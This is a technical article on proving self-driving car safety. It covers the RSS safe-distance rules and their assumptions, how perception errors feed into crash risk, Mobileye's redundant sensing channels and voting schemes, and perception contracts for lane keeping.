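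At any later moment when the gap is safe and no collision has happened yet, the gap either stays safe from then on or at some point becomes too small. If it stays safe, there will be no collision, because two cars have to get too close before they can touch. If it becomes too small, the proper response begins at the first moment this happens. The safe distance is just large enough for that response to work even in the worst case, so the car either regains a safe gap or stops without hitting anything. A new stretch begins when the car regains a safe gap or, if it stopped, when it next moves off, which it may do only with a safe gap. The same reasoning applies to each new stretch, so it covers the whole journey.

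Hasuo checks that the formula prevents a collision at every instant of the braking by comparing the two cars' speeds over time. As long as b is smaller than B, the gap is narrowest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so if the cars are apart at both moments, they are apart throughout. A computer can therefore establish that the cars will stay apart for the next eight seconds by checking a few current distances and speeds.

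On a road with several lanes, RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that has come up behind another must brake, while a car drifting towards its neighbour must stop drifting.

In heavy traffic, the planner calculates a separate limit on the car's acceleration for each road user and applies the strictest one. These limits never contradict each other, partly because RSS never requires a car to speed up for someone approaching from behind. Checking road users one at a time reduces the computation needed, but it also means that if one is missing from the list, the rest of the calculation stays the same.

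### Responsibility is not the absence of crashes

No rule can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars in front, behind and on both sides, cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car could avoid such positions only by staying parked.

RSS therefore makes a claim about responsibility, which it assigns to any road user that failed to respond properly before a crash. By that definition, a car that always responds properly is never responsible. The mathematics is needed to show that the definition is sensible. It proves that such a car will not hit a car ahead that keeps to the braking limit, and that there would be no collisions if every road user responded properly.

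A car that follows every RSS rule can still crash. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light. RSS allows an approaching car to assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS.

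Some crashes have no clearly responsible party. A car may be following another at a safe distance when the car ahead swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle. The following car may not be able to stop in time. RSS allows the following car to assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. In this case the assumption is false, but the car that swerved is not in the collision.

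Hasuo sees a practical use for this distinction, because manufacturers currently cannot tell which crashes they will have to pay for. Passengers and pedestrians may care more about how many crashes happen, which the theorem does not estimate.

### What the proof assumes

A car that follows the rules is certain not to cause a crash only if all of the following hold:

- Other road users stay within the limits that RSS treats as reasonable. The car in front does not reverse or brake harder than B, and people and vehicles hidden from view do not appear at extreme speeds.
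- The car can actually brake at b, which depends on the road surface among other things, and starts to do so within the response time.
- The hardware works, and the software carries out the rules as written.
- The rules cover the situation. Hasuo notes that each kind of situation needs its own rule and proof, and that there are a huge number of kinds.
- The sensing state is correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues develop their planner for what they call "an utopic sensing state", one that matches the world exactly, and deal with errors separately.

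Engineers can make some of these assumptions safer by choosing more cautious values. A driver cannot know exactly how hard the car in front can brake. Raising B, the assumed maximum, covers more cars but lengthens the gap. At the extreme, the formula treats every car ahead as already stationary, which in the example would increase the safe gap from 79 m to 135 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because choosing them means deciding what drivers may expect of each other.

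RSS has an adjustable response time and adjustable braking limits, but its basic formula has no allowance for a wrong distance or an undetected car. Hasuo recommends having a complex planner drive most of the time and a simple controller brake whenever an RSS condition is about to fail, which avoids having to verify the complex planner. But if the check that triggers the takeover uses the same sensing state as the planner, and the car ahead is missing from that state, the simple controller will not brake for it.

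### Errors of degree

When the perception system detects the car ahead but measures it slightly wrong, the formula gives the resulting shortfall. The table starts with the 79 m gap from the example and changes one value at a time.

| What is actually true | Gap needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The front car is travelling at 27 m/s, not 30 | 90 m | 10.7 m |
| The rear car is travelling at 31 m/s, not 30 | 87.5 m | 8.4 m |
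| The car responds 0.1 s later than assumed | 84 m | 4.7 m |
| The gap is 5 m shorter than measured | 79 m | 5 m |

An error of 1 m/s in the car's own speed changes the required following distance more than twice as much as the same error in the front car's speed. Delay also adds a lot to that distance, because the car is covering 30 m every second and may be accelerating.

These shortfalls matter only when several other things go wrong together. Suppose the front car that is really travelling at 27 m/s brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car accelerates until it responds, as late as the rules allow. The rear car will then hit the front car if it brakes at 4 m/s², but not if it brakes at 4.4 m/s². Most cars can brake much harder than that on a dry road, so the rear car would probably still avoid a collision, but the error means this is no longer guaranteed.

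Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that ordinary measurement errors rarely become dangerous, because a car driving for comfort already keeps well beyond the minimum distances. This argument is convincing for a car on a quiet motorway, but less so for a merge in dense traffic, where the car may have to accept a gap close to the minimum or not merge at all.

### Missing objects and wrong meanings

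A missed car is a different kind of error because there is no shortfall to calculate. The planner never applies the formula to a car that is missing from the sensing state. It follows the strictest limit set by the road users in that state, so if the next one is 200 m further on, it may well speed up.

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, put missed objects and wrong distances into a single test. An error makes a dangerous situation look safe when

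perceived distance > RSS safe distance > real distance

A missed object counts as infinitely far away, so it passes the test even when the real gap is too small. Such an error is a *dangerous miss*. A 5 m error in distance is a dangerous miss only if the real gap is within 5 m of the limit.

Errors of meaning can be as serious as missed objects, even when the measurement is nearly right. In the earlier example, a stopped vehicle is 150 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. With the values used above, RSS requires a gap of 135 m to a stationary vehicle, so the car has about half a second before it must respond. If the sensing state places the vehicle 5 m too near or too far along the lane, the error is a third of the 15 m margin. If it places the vehicle 5 m to the side, on the hard shoulder, the lateral distance counts as safe. RSS then never classifies the situation as dangerous and requires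 no response, however close the car gets.

A misread traffic light can have a similar effect. In RSS, lights determine which route has priority, and a car on the priority route may drive normally if the others can stop before the junction. A planner that receives "green" for a red light will apply the formulas correctly but with the priorities reversed. It still has to brake for a car it sees entering the junction, if there is room, but it will not slow down in advance.

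The opposite of a dangerous miss is a *dangerous false alarm*, in which the car mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one and reacts in a risky way, typically by braking hard at speed with someone close behind. The RSS rules forbid a front car to brake harder than B but do not require a good reason for braking. If a car brakes at 7 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist and a tailgater hits it, the tailgater is responsible under RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still count such false alarms as safety-critical errors, which is surely right, but it means that their safety target for perception covers crashes that are someone else's fault under their theorem.

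### A limit on the total risk

Perception errors do not make the theorem useless. If every assumption holds, the car does not cause a crash. It follows that whenever the car does cause one, at least one assumption must have failed. For any period of driving, this gives

P(the car causes a crash) ≤ P(dangerous perception error) + P(another assumption fails)

where P means probability. The inequality holds even if the failures are related, for example because fog both hides a car and leads its driver to brake unusually hard. It is only an upper limit, since many failures end harmlessly.

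The inequality also shows where further effort is worthwhile. If a dangerous perception error occurs once in 100,000 hours and some other assumption fails once in 10 million hours, the limit is 1.01 crashes per 100,000 hours. Making everything except perception 100 times more reliable would lower that limit by about 1%.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the chance of a crash that is the car's fault to be about one in a billion per hour of driving. For an American who drives 300 hours a year, that is about one such crash every 3.3 million years. Their proof rules out errors in the planner's logic as a cause of these crashes, provided the software implements that logic correctly. Perception must meet the target by other means, so they propose combining several sensing systems by majority vote, which lets the others override one system's mistake.

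The inequality also allows for failures that do not come from perception. Waymo's cars that drove around stopped school buses in 2025 had detected the buses. A rule about safe distances would not have prevented this, because the danger came from children who might cross, not from the bus itself. A set of rules has to cover such situations too.

### Why long errors matter more than brief ones

If the car ahead vanishes from the sensing state for a single planning cycle just as it starts to brake, this has the same effect as adding 0.1 s to the response time, which uses up 4.7 m of the 79 m gap. If it vanishes for a full second and the planner speeds up in the meantime, this uses up 48 m, more than half of the gap. In the example of the stopped vehicle wrongly placed on the shoulder, a car that keeps its speed can still stop in time if the error clears within about 2.6 seconds, but only by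 braking at 8 m/s² after its half-second response. If the error lasts longer, the car will hit the vehicle.

The usual scores for detectors, such as recall, do not distinguish brief errors from long ones. Suppose a detector running at ten frames per second misses a particular car in 1% of frames, so its recall is 99%. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the car in ten given frames in a row would be negligible, at one in 10²⁰. But the cause of a miss, such as glare or an unusually shaped trailer, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If one miss makes a miss in the next frame 90% likely, the chance of ten in a row rises to about one in 260, although recall is still 99%.

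### From perception errors to crashes

The inequality gives a ceiling, and several groups have tried to estimate how far below it the real risk lies. An early attempt came from Oboril and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye. They assumed that planning errors were already under control, thanks to a model such as RSS, and estimated the crash rate as

crash rate = rate of perception errors × share of driving in which such an error causes a crash

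The second quantity came from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. A situation counted if the car ahead was slowing down, or if the follower was less than five seconds from reaching it. This happened about 20% of the time, so roughly one serious miss in five would lead to a crash. False alarms mattered much less in this traffic. One would cause a severe collision only if it lasted a full second and the car behind was within 20 m at 130 km/h.

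The same paper estimates that German drivers have a crash with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours on motorways. To reach one such crash in 100,000 hours, a self-driving car could have at most one serious miss every 20,000 hours. The researchers then tested a lidar-only detector from academic research on 1.4 hours of recorded driving. It produced three serious misses lasting 17 frames in total, which they converted to 12.1 errors per hour and a severe crash about every 25 minutes. They chose the detector only to illustrate the method, and they assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still while the car approached at the speed limit, so these figures are not an estimate for a commercial car.

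The crash rate in this example also depends heavily on what counts as one error. Oboril and colleagues treated each frame as a new event, so, as they acknowledged, their model does not distinguish one miss of 500 frames from 100 misses of five frames. Counting the three misses as three events would give a crash every 2.3 hours instead of every 25 minutes, with the same detector and data.

Multiplying the rate of serious misses by the share of situations that are dangerous also assumes that the two are independent. Suppose 10% of driving is in fog, where the detector makes ten serious misses per 1,000 hours and 40% of situations are dangerous. In clear weather, it makes one serious miss per 1,000 hours and 20% of situations are dangerous. Multiplying the overall averages gives 0.42 crashes per 1,000 hours, but calculating the rate for each kind of weather and adding the results, weighted by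 driving time, gives 0.58. The model can be split by condition in this way if there is enough data from each.

Another approach is to put errors into a simulated car and count the collisions. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), using a junction without traffic lights where the car had to find a gap between five vehicles with right of way. They ran 8,695 simulations with ordinary sensor noise and 9,661 with errors added between the perception system and the planner. Collisions occurred in about 1% of the ordinary runs. The table shows how each type of error changed the odds of a collision.

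| Added error | Odds of a collision, relative to ordinary runs |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing | 5.2 |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.9 |
| All positions are rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 |
| A vehicle that does not exist | 2.2 |
| The sensing state arrives late | 1.8 |
| All distances are too long or too short | 1.5 (could be chance) |

Failing to detect vehicles was worse than misjudging their distance, as one would expect from the RSS formula, although this planner did not use RSS. A delay of 0.29 s made no detectable difference, but a delay of 0.58 s tripled the odds of a collision. A planner can tolerate some delay if it has time to spare, but beyond that the risk rises quickly.

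The same experiment also compared flickering errors with lasting ones. In half of the runs with added errors, the software decided at random in every cycle, about 70 times a second, whether the error was present. In the other half it decided once, at the start, so the error either lasted for the whole run or never appeared. The probabilities were the same, so errors were present about 18% of the time on average in both halves. Compared with runs without added errors, the odds of a collision were 2.3 times as high in the first half and 3.9 times as high in the second. Only about 18% of the runs in the second half contained an error, so the odds in those runs must have been higher still, roughly 17 times the ordinary level if the rest of that half had ordinary odds.

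These figures warrant some caution. Nascimento and colleagues simulated one junction with a deliberately simple planner, and some results reflect the junction's layout. For example, the odds of a collision fell to a quarter of the ordinary level when the missing or imaginary vehicle was third in line. The researchers also report that added errors brought the car 1.6 m closer to other vehicles on average, from 8.6 m to 7.0 m, but the errors alone cannot explain this. With lasting errors, the average distance fell by 1.7 m, yet only 18% of runs contained an error. To produce the whole reduction, each of those runs would have needed to bring the car more than 9 m closer, from an average of 8.6 m, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision counts look more trustworthy because they stayed near the ordinary level when errors were very rare.

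In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model a drive as random moves between eight states, defined by whether the car is at a junction, whether it is moving fast or slowly, and whether it is braking. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states. The model treats each episode of braking as a hazard, which the perception system may detect at once or miss for a while. They then calculated the chance of a crash within 9,100 hours, about a year of non-stop driving.

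The chance of a serious crash was 0.1% with a perfect planner and a perception system that overlooked one hazard in 1,000, and 1.2% with perfect perception and a planner that failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵. When the researchers combined both kinds of failure, the result depended almost entirely on the planner's failure rate and hardly at all on how long a hazard went unnoticed.

This seems to contradict the fault-injection results, probably because of the numbers chosen. As Popov and colleagues note, a probability per hazard cannot be compared with a failure rate over time, so the calculation cannot show that planners are less reliable than perception systems. Overlooking a hazard is also almost harmless in the model. Most of its calculations assume that no crash can happen until the car has noticed the hazard, although a crash before then is the most obvious danger of noticing it late. In the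 recordings, a car driving fast between junctions began to brake well over 100 times per hour. Even at ten hazards an hour, a year's driving would include 91,000, of which the car would overlook 91. Yet the chance of any crash, serious or minor, was only about 0.2%. Fewer than one in 40,000 overlooked hazards would therefore lead to a crash, although the car takes between 0.8 and 2.9 seconds on average to notice them. Many of these hazards are routine braking that would resolve itself, but the figure still looks very optimistic.

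The planner in this model includes any safety monitor that checks its decisions. If planner failures do cause most of the risk, a monitor that correctly enforces proven rules would remove most of that risk, and overlooked hazards would make up a much larger share of the remaining risk.

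## The case for proving the driving rules and duplicating the sensing

Mobileye's engineers guard against planning errors by proving that the planner's rules are safe. For perception errors, they build several systems that work separately, measure how often each one fails, and combine them so that a single failure does no harm.

### Why planning and perception need different evidence

Engineers can count perception errors because there is a right answer to compare with. If the system does not report a car in front, two people looking at the scene would agree that it is wrong. Mobileye contrasts this with deciding whether to yield at an intersection, where one person may think it safer to yield and another may prefer to go first, thinking it safer to keep traffic moving. People often judge the decision only after a crash, when they already know the outcome.

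Unlike reducing perception errors, which always improves the car, making the planner more cautious can make the car worse. On a residential street lined with parked cars, the safest planner would drive so slowly, in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out, that it would block the road. Somebody has to decide how much risk is reasonable, so Mobileye wants regulators to set the limits in RSS.

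Engineers can test new perception software on old sensor recordings as often as they like. They cannot test a planner this way, because its decisions change what happens next. If the new version pulls out where the old one waited, the recording does not show how other drivers would have reacted. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that every new version of a planner would need about a billion hours of new road testing to validate the level of safety they want.

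Mobileye's researchers do not think a simulator solves this problem. Suppose a simulator perfectly predicts one planner's crash rate. Engineers then change the planner, and the new version very occasionally makes an odd move that confuses human drivers. The old planner never made that move, so its results could not show whether the simulated drivers respond to it realistically. Because RSS does not rely on predicting other drivers, Mobileye sets a target of zero for crashes caused by the planner.

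The separation is not quite complete, because how a car drives affects what its sensors can detect. A car that follows lorries closely has a worse view than one that hangs back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the effect minor and propose to correct for it by altering the recordings. That seems reasonable on a motorway but less convincing at a blind junction, where the view depends on how far the car creeps forward.

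### What counts as good enough sensing

Since some perception errors are unavoidable, Mobileye needed a definition of acceptable sensing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues judge an error by how much it worsens the car's next action. Let s be the true state of the road and ŝ the state that the perception system reports. Let π(s) be the action that the planner picks for state s, and let Q(s, a) be the planner's score for action a when the true state is s. A report is accurate enough if

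Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε

The left side is the true value of the action the car picks based on its imperfect description. The right side is the value of the best action, minus a small allowance ε. The perception system must meet this condition with probability at least 1 − δ. The researchers call such a system *probably approximately correct*, a term from machine learning theory. Developers can set several pairs of ε and δ, for example to allow small losses fairly often and large ones almost never.

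In the earlier example, the car should brake at 3 m/s² for a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. If the perception system places the vehicle 15 m too far away, the planner brakes at 2.7 m/s² and can correct this a moment later. If the system places the vehicle 5 m to the side, on the hard shoulder, the planner does not brake at all. If the true scores are 0.90 for braking at 3 m/s², 0.88 for braking at 2.7 m/s² and 0.20 for not braking, then with ε = 0.05 the 15 m error is acceptable and the 5 m error is not.

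Measuring in metres therefore ranks these two errors the wrong way round, so Mobileye measures sideways position in lane widths. Its software finds the nearest point on the lane's centre line and divides the distance to that point by the width of the lane. It measures error along the road as a share of the distance ahead. The overall error is the larger of the two results. The 15 m error counts as 0.1, while the 5 m error in a lane 3.5 m wide counts as 1.4.

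Lane widths also work better than metres where the road changes shape. When a car follows the edge of a widening lane, its distance from the lane's centre line grows in metres, although it is not changing lanes, but stays at half a lane width. Cameras are well suited to this measurement because the lane markings and the vehicle appear in the same image.

The paper then links measurement error to the quality of the car's decisions. Suppose a measurement error of size d never changes any action's score by more than L × d. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that errors of up to ε/L are then acceptable. The correct limit is half that, ε/(2L), because the same error can lower the right action's score and raise the wrong action's score.

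This slip does not affect the argument, but the condition is hard to meet when a vehicle is near the edge of a lane. If moving the vehicle by a fifth of a lane width raises the score for not braking from 0.2 to 0.9, L is at least 3.5. With ε = 0.05, the sideways position must then be accurate to within about 2.5 cm. A planner that slows down for anything close to the edge needs less precision, because its scores change more gradually.

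This definition applies to how well the car drives from moment to moment, which the paper calls comfort. Dangerous misses and dangerous false alarms have a separate, much stricter limit of one in a billion per hour.

### Voting among three subsystems

Testing a single perception system against that limit would take about a billion hours of recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose building three subsystems instead, each engineered independently and based on a different technology. Each subsystem decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority.

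The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Suppose each does so with a probability of at most p per hour. If the misses were independent, any given pair would both miss with a probability of at most p². To allow for some dependence, the researchers multiply this by a factor c:

P(both miss) ≤ c × p × p

Three subsystems form three pairs, so the chance that at least one pair fails is at most 3cp². The same reasoning gives 3cp² for dangerous false alarms, and adding the two gives

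P(dangerous error after voting) ≤ 6cp²

If each subsystem has at most one dangerous miss and one dangerous false alarm per 100,000 hours, then p = 10⁻⁵. With c = 1, the limit is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target of 10⁻⁹. Engineers can then test each subsystem on the order of 100,000 hours of recordings instead of a billion.

Only a little dependence is tolerable, though, because the limit exceeds the target once c is greater than 10⁻⁹ / (6 × 10⁻¹⁰), or about 1.7. The table shows what different values of c mean when p = 10⁻⁵.

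| c | If one subsystem fails, chance that a given other one does too | Limit on dangerous errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1.7 | 1 in 60,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Voting helps even in the last row, since a single subsystem would make up to 2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous errors per hour, about 33 times as many as with voting. But even with voting, the car would miss its target by a factor of 600. Better subsystems can make up for dependence, though slowly. If c is 100 times higher, p has to be 10 times lower.

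The formula also depends on using an hour as the unit of time. It counts two failures as simultaneous if they happen within the same hour, even if each lasts only a second. For independent failures of one second, the true rate of overlap would be about 1,800 times lower than the formula gives. The main worry is therefore shared causes, which make two subsystems fail at the same moment, rather than coincidence. Whatever the unit, meeting the target requires no more than about one joint failure for every 60,000 failures of single subsystems.

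Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect c to be small because different sensors fail for different reasons. For example, bad weather affects cameras, and stray metal objects cause radar errors. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they expect it to make the camera miss real objects and the lidar report false ones, so the two errors would not form a majority. They also expect the lidar's false reports to make the car drive slowly, so that an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm. Testing the subsystems one at a time measures p but not c, so the saving in test data depends on this reasoning being right.

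The required failure rate also depends on what engineers count as a failure. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), a paper from Mobileye's parent company Intel, counts a sensing error only if it stops the car from obeying RSS. Failing to detect an object 50 m from the roadside does not count, nor does missing a car in one frame out of 60 if the planner would have done the same thing. The paper also suggests that when the system keeps reclassifying an object, RSS can assume the worst reasonable behaviour for any of the possible classes. Such a rule might have helped in the Tempe crash.

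### Two complete channels

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two fleets of test cars, one without radar or lidar and the other without cameras. The company ran them separately to check that the camera channel and the radar and lidar channel of its later design can each work without the other. Each channel applies RSS to its own model of the road. Mobileye also duplicates methods within a channel. For example, the camera software detects vehicles both by recognizing their appearance and by comparing the views from several cameras.

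Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, he presented an unedited 40-minute drive through Jerusalem by a car with 12 cameras and no other sensors, interrupted only to change the battery of the drone filming it. The video shows that a camera channel can handle difficult traffic, but it is far too short to estimate a failure rate per 10,000 hours.

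That is the rate Weast proposes for each channel. If the channels fail independently, both fail together about once in 10⁸ hours. This is 2,000 times safer than a human driver by the paper's own figure of one injury crash per 50,000 hours of human driving, though Weast calls it 10,000 times safer. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* says that tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate each channel, while a system that fuses its sensors before building a model of the road needs hundreds of millions.

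With only two channels, however, there is no majority when they disagree. Suppose each has one dangerous miss and one dangerous false alarm per 10,000 hours. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports a danger, misses fall to one in 10⁸ hours but false alarms double to one in 5,000 hours. If it brakes only when both channels agree, false alarms fall to one in 10⁸ hours but misses double to one in 5,000 hours. Weast accepts more false alarms, arguing that a driver who keeps a safe distance will not hit a car that brakes unnecessarily, but drivers often follow more closely than that.

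A radar and lidar channel also cannot read the colour of a traffic light, so it cannot correct a camera channel that mistakes red for green. The squared error rate applies only to things that both channels can sense.

In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz use a small mathematical example to argue against feeding every sensor into one large network. Such a network would learn how to weigh the sensors, so Mobileye could avoid the problem of combining channels. In the example, three sensors each give the wrong answer with probability ε, independently. Two of them, which stand for radar and lidar, give the answer directly. The third stands for the camera, and the network has to multiply three of its inputs together to get the answer. Training a separate network for each sensor and taking a vote gives an error of about 3ε². A single network trained on all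 three sensors at once has an error that stays near ε for about 1/ε times as long as it would take to learn the camera alone.

This happens because the network learns to use the easy sensors first. When ε is one in 1,000, those two sensors both give the right answer in about 998 of every 1,000 examples, so the network gains almost nothing by learning to use the camera. This example shows that the problem can occur, but not that it does in a real car. Engineers might reduce it by switching off the lidar and radar inputs during part of the training. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2016) had earlier presented constructed cases in which a single network needs exponentially more training examples than a system built from separate modules.

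### A vote for choices that are not yes or no

A majority vote can decide whether a situation is dangerous because there are only two possible answers. But if three systems each draw the path of the lane ahead, they may produce three different curves, with no majority. Averaging the curves doesn't solve this, because the average of a lane that forks left and one that forks right may run straight into the barrier between them.

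Mobileye's answer is the *primary-guardian-fallback* scheme. The Primary predicts where the lane goes, and the Guardian only checks whether that prediction is valid. If it is, the car uses it; otherwise, the car uses the prediction of the Fallback, a separate system that does the same job as the Primary.

Suppose each of the three fails with probability ε, independently of the others. The result is wrong in three cases:

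- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian approves it, with probability ε².
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects it and the Fallback is also wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
- The Primary is right, but the Guardian rejects it and the Fallback is wrong, again with probability ε²(1 − ε).

These add up to 3ε² − 2ε³, the error rate of a two-out-of-three vote. If each system fails once in 1,000 decisions, the combination fails about three times in a million. For a yes-or-no choice such as whether to brake, the scheme becomes a majority vote. Mobileye's example uses a camera as Primary, a radar as Guardian and a lidar as Fallback. If the camera and radar disagree, the lidar's output must match one of theirs.

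The Primary/Guardian scheme depends on independence as much as voting does, and independence may be harder to achieve with a Guardian. If the Guardian checks a lane prediction using the same worn road markings that caused the Primary's error, it is likely to approve the wrong prediction.

### From one number to "unreasonable risk"

In 2017, Mobileye expected society to demand a fatality rate a thousand times lower than human drivers'. In 2020, Shashua gave a commercial reason for the same thousandfold improvement. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving five hours a day, covers 500,000 hours daily. If humans have one injury crash per 50,000 hours, a fleet ten times safer would still have one every day, which Shashua called "an unbearable result". A fleet a thousand times safer would have one about every 100 days.

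In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require a self-driving car to fail no more often than human drivers and to pose no "unreasonable risk". They argue that the average human failure rate is a poor standard by itself, because drunk and distracted drivers raise it and because people also expect drivers to take care in very rare situations.

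Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* summarizes how the company assigns a method to each type of error.

| Type of error | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Planning error | Misjudging what another driver intends | RSS |
| Identifiable fault | A broken sensor or corrupted memory | Fault detection and backups, under the standard ISO 26262 |
| Reproducible error | Failing to detect a baby lying on the road | Removing it if the risk is unreasonable, under the standard ISO 21448 |
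| "Black swan" | A rare mistake by a neural network that nobody can predict or reproduce | Primary-guardian-fallback |

A purely numerical target was not enough. If a self-driving car meets a baby on the road once in ten billion hours, a car that never detects babies still meets a limit of one crash in a billion hours. Under the new rule, engineers who can reproduce such a failure on a test track have to fix it, however rare it is, but Mobileye treats two tyres going flat at the same moment as a reasonable risk. The company itself draws the line between the two and promises to be open about where it lies. Regulators and the public can then dispute that specific line, which may still be in the wrong place.

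The lower numerical target also makes the argument for redundancy much easier to make. Mobileye defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash, so its failure rate can be compared directly with the human crash rate. Suppose each of three subsystems has one dangerous miss and one dangerous false alarm per 10,000 hours. The system can then match a rate of one crash in 50,000 hours with c as high as 333. At that limit, when one subsystem fails, a given other one can fail with it one time in 30, so the subsystems no longer need to be nearly independent. Under the old target, with the better subsystems of 2017, the limit was one time in 60,000. But by Shashua's 2020 calculation, a fleet that only just met the human rate would have ten injury crashes a day. On its page about redundancy, Mobileye still says that self-driving cars need to be several orders of magnitude safer than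 human drivers.

Mobileye's technology has changed too. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes a mixture of end-to-end learning and separate modules, with RSS still supplying the safety rules. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz include a network that goes straight from sensor data to driving commands, but only as an extra component with a low reliability requirement. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that the company now relies heavily on simulation to train its planner in how other road users react. This is compatible with Mobileye's doubts about simulators in 2017, as long as RSS checks the planner's choices and nobody treats the simulated crash rate as proof of safety. For perception, Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* describes a tool called Meteor that searches millions of hours of recorded driving for weaknesses that engineers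 can reproduce and fix.

Mobileye's products use these ideas to different degrees. SuperVision, a hands-free driver-assistance system, uses technology from the camera channel, with the human driver as backup. Chauffeur adds radar and lidar so that the driver can look away on motorways at up to 130 km/h. In early 2025, Mobileye planned to launch it with Audi in 2027. Drive is the driverless version, for robotaxis and shuttles. In March 2026, the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for approval under European Union rules, according to Mobileye (2026). The year-long review covered the company's processes, policies and division of responsibilities, not how often its sensors fail together.

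Mobileye also plans to run its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*). The cars will use Drive, in which independent sensing systems run in parallel and check one another (Techtime, *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*). Recordings from these cars could help Mobileye estimate c by showing how often two systems make the same mistake at the same time.

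## The case for proving safety within stated limits on perception error

Mobileye proves that its driving rules are safe for a car that perceives correctly, and measures perception failures separately. Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and several research groups include perception error in the proof instead. They state a limit on perception error, prove that the car stays safe within that limit, and test whether the perception system stays within it.

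Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares the idea to driving with an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows that the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 mph below the limit. This works even with a poor speedometer, as long as the 5 mph figure is correct.

### Perception contracts

Mitra and his colleagues call such a limit a *perception contract*. Let x be the true state, such as the car's position in its lane, and let e stand for conditions such as light and weather. The perception system turns these into a report h(x, e), the controller g turns a report into an action, and f gives the state that follows. Engineers choose a set R of safe states that the car should never leave. The contract M then lists, for each true state x, the set M(x) of acceptable reports. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026),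 in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, require two things of it:

- **Correctness:** for every x in R and every report z in M(x), the next state f(x, g(z)) is also in R.
- **Conformance:** for every x in R and all the conditions e that the contract covers, the actual report h(x, e) is in M(x).

If correctness and conformance both hold, a car that starts in the set of states R stays there, because every step leads from one state in R to another. Engineers can prove correctness because it depends only on the controller and the vehicle's motion, but they test conformance because it depends on a neural network and every image the network might receive.

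How much perception error a controller can tolerate depends on where the car is and what the engineers want to prove. Suppose the steering corrects half of whatever sideways offset the camera measures. If the car is 1 m right of the lane's centre and the camera measures z metres, the car ends up 1 − z/2 metres right of centre. The table gives the acceptable camera readings for two goals, ignoring heading and speed.

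| True offset | Goal: stay within 1.2 m of the centre | Goal: never move further from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −2.4 to 2.4 m | exactly 0 m |
| 0.1 m | −2.2 to 2.6 m | 0 to 0.4 m |
| 1.0 m | −0.4 to 4.4 m | 0 to 4.0 m |
| 1.2 m | 0 to 4.8 m | 0 to 4.8 m |

Either goal keeps the car within 1.2 m of the centre if it starts there. But the stricter goal allows no perception error when the car is perfectly centred, because any falsely perceived offset would move it off centre.

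Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, ran into this problem with a simulated electric vehicle that used a lane-detection network called LaneNet. They considered positions up to 1.2 m from the centre, with the lane's edges 2 m away, and headings up to 15° off. They divided this range into as many as 160 cells and built the contract in five steps:

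1. For each cell, they generated at least 300 images of straight roads by day and at dawn, and recorded LaneNet's reports.
2. They fitted a linear formula that predicts LaneNet's typical report from the true position. This absorbs any steady bias, such as always placing the car slightly too far left.
3. An optimizer searched for the report nearest to the typical one that would make the controller miss its goal. The contract accepts everything nearer than that.
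4. A program-checking tool verified the controller's code, with the contract standing in for the camera and the network.
5. The researchers counted how many reports on a set of test images fell within the contract.

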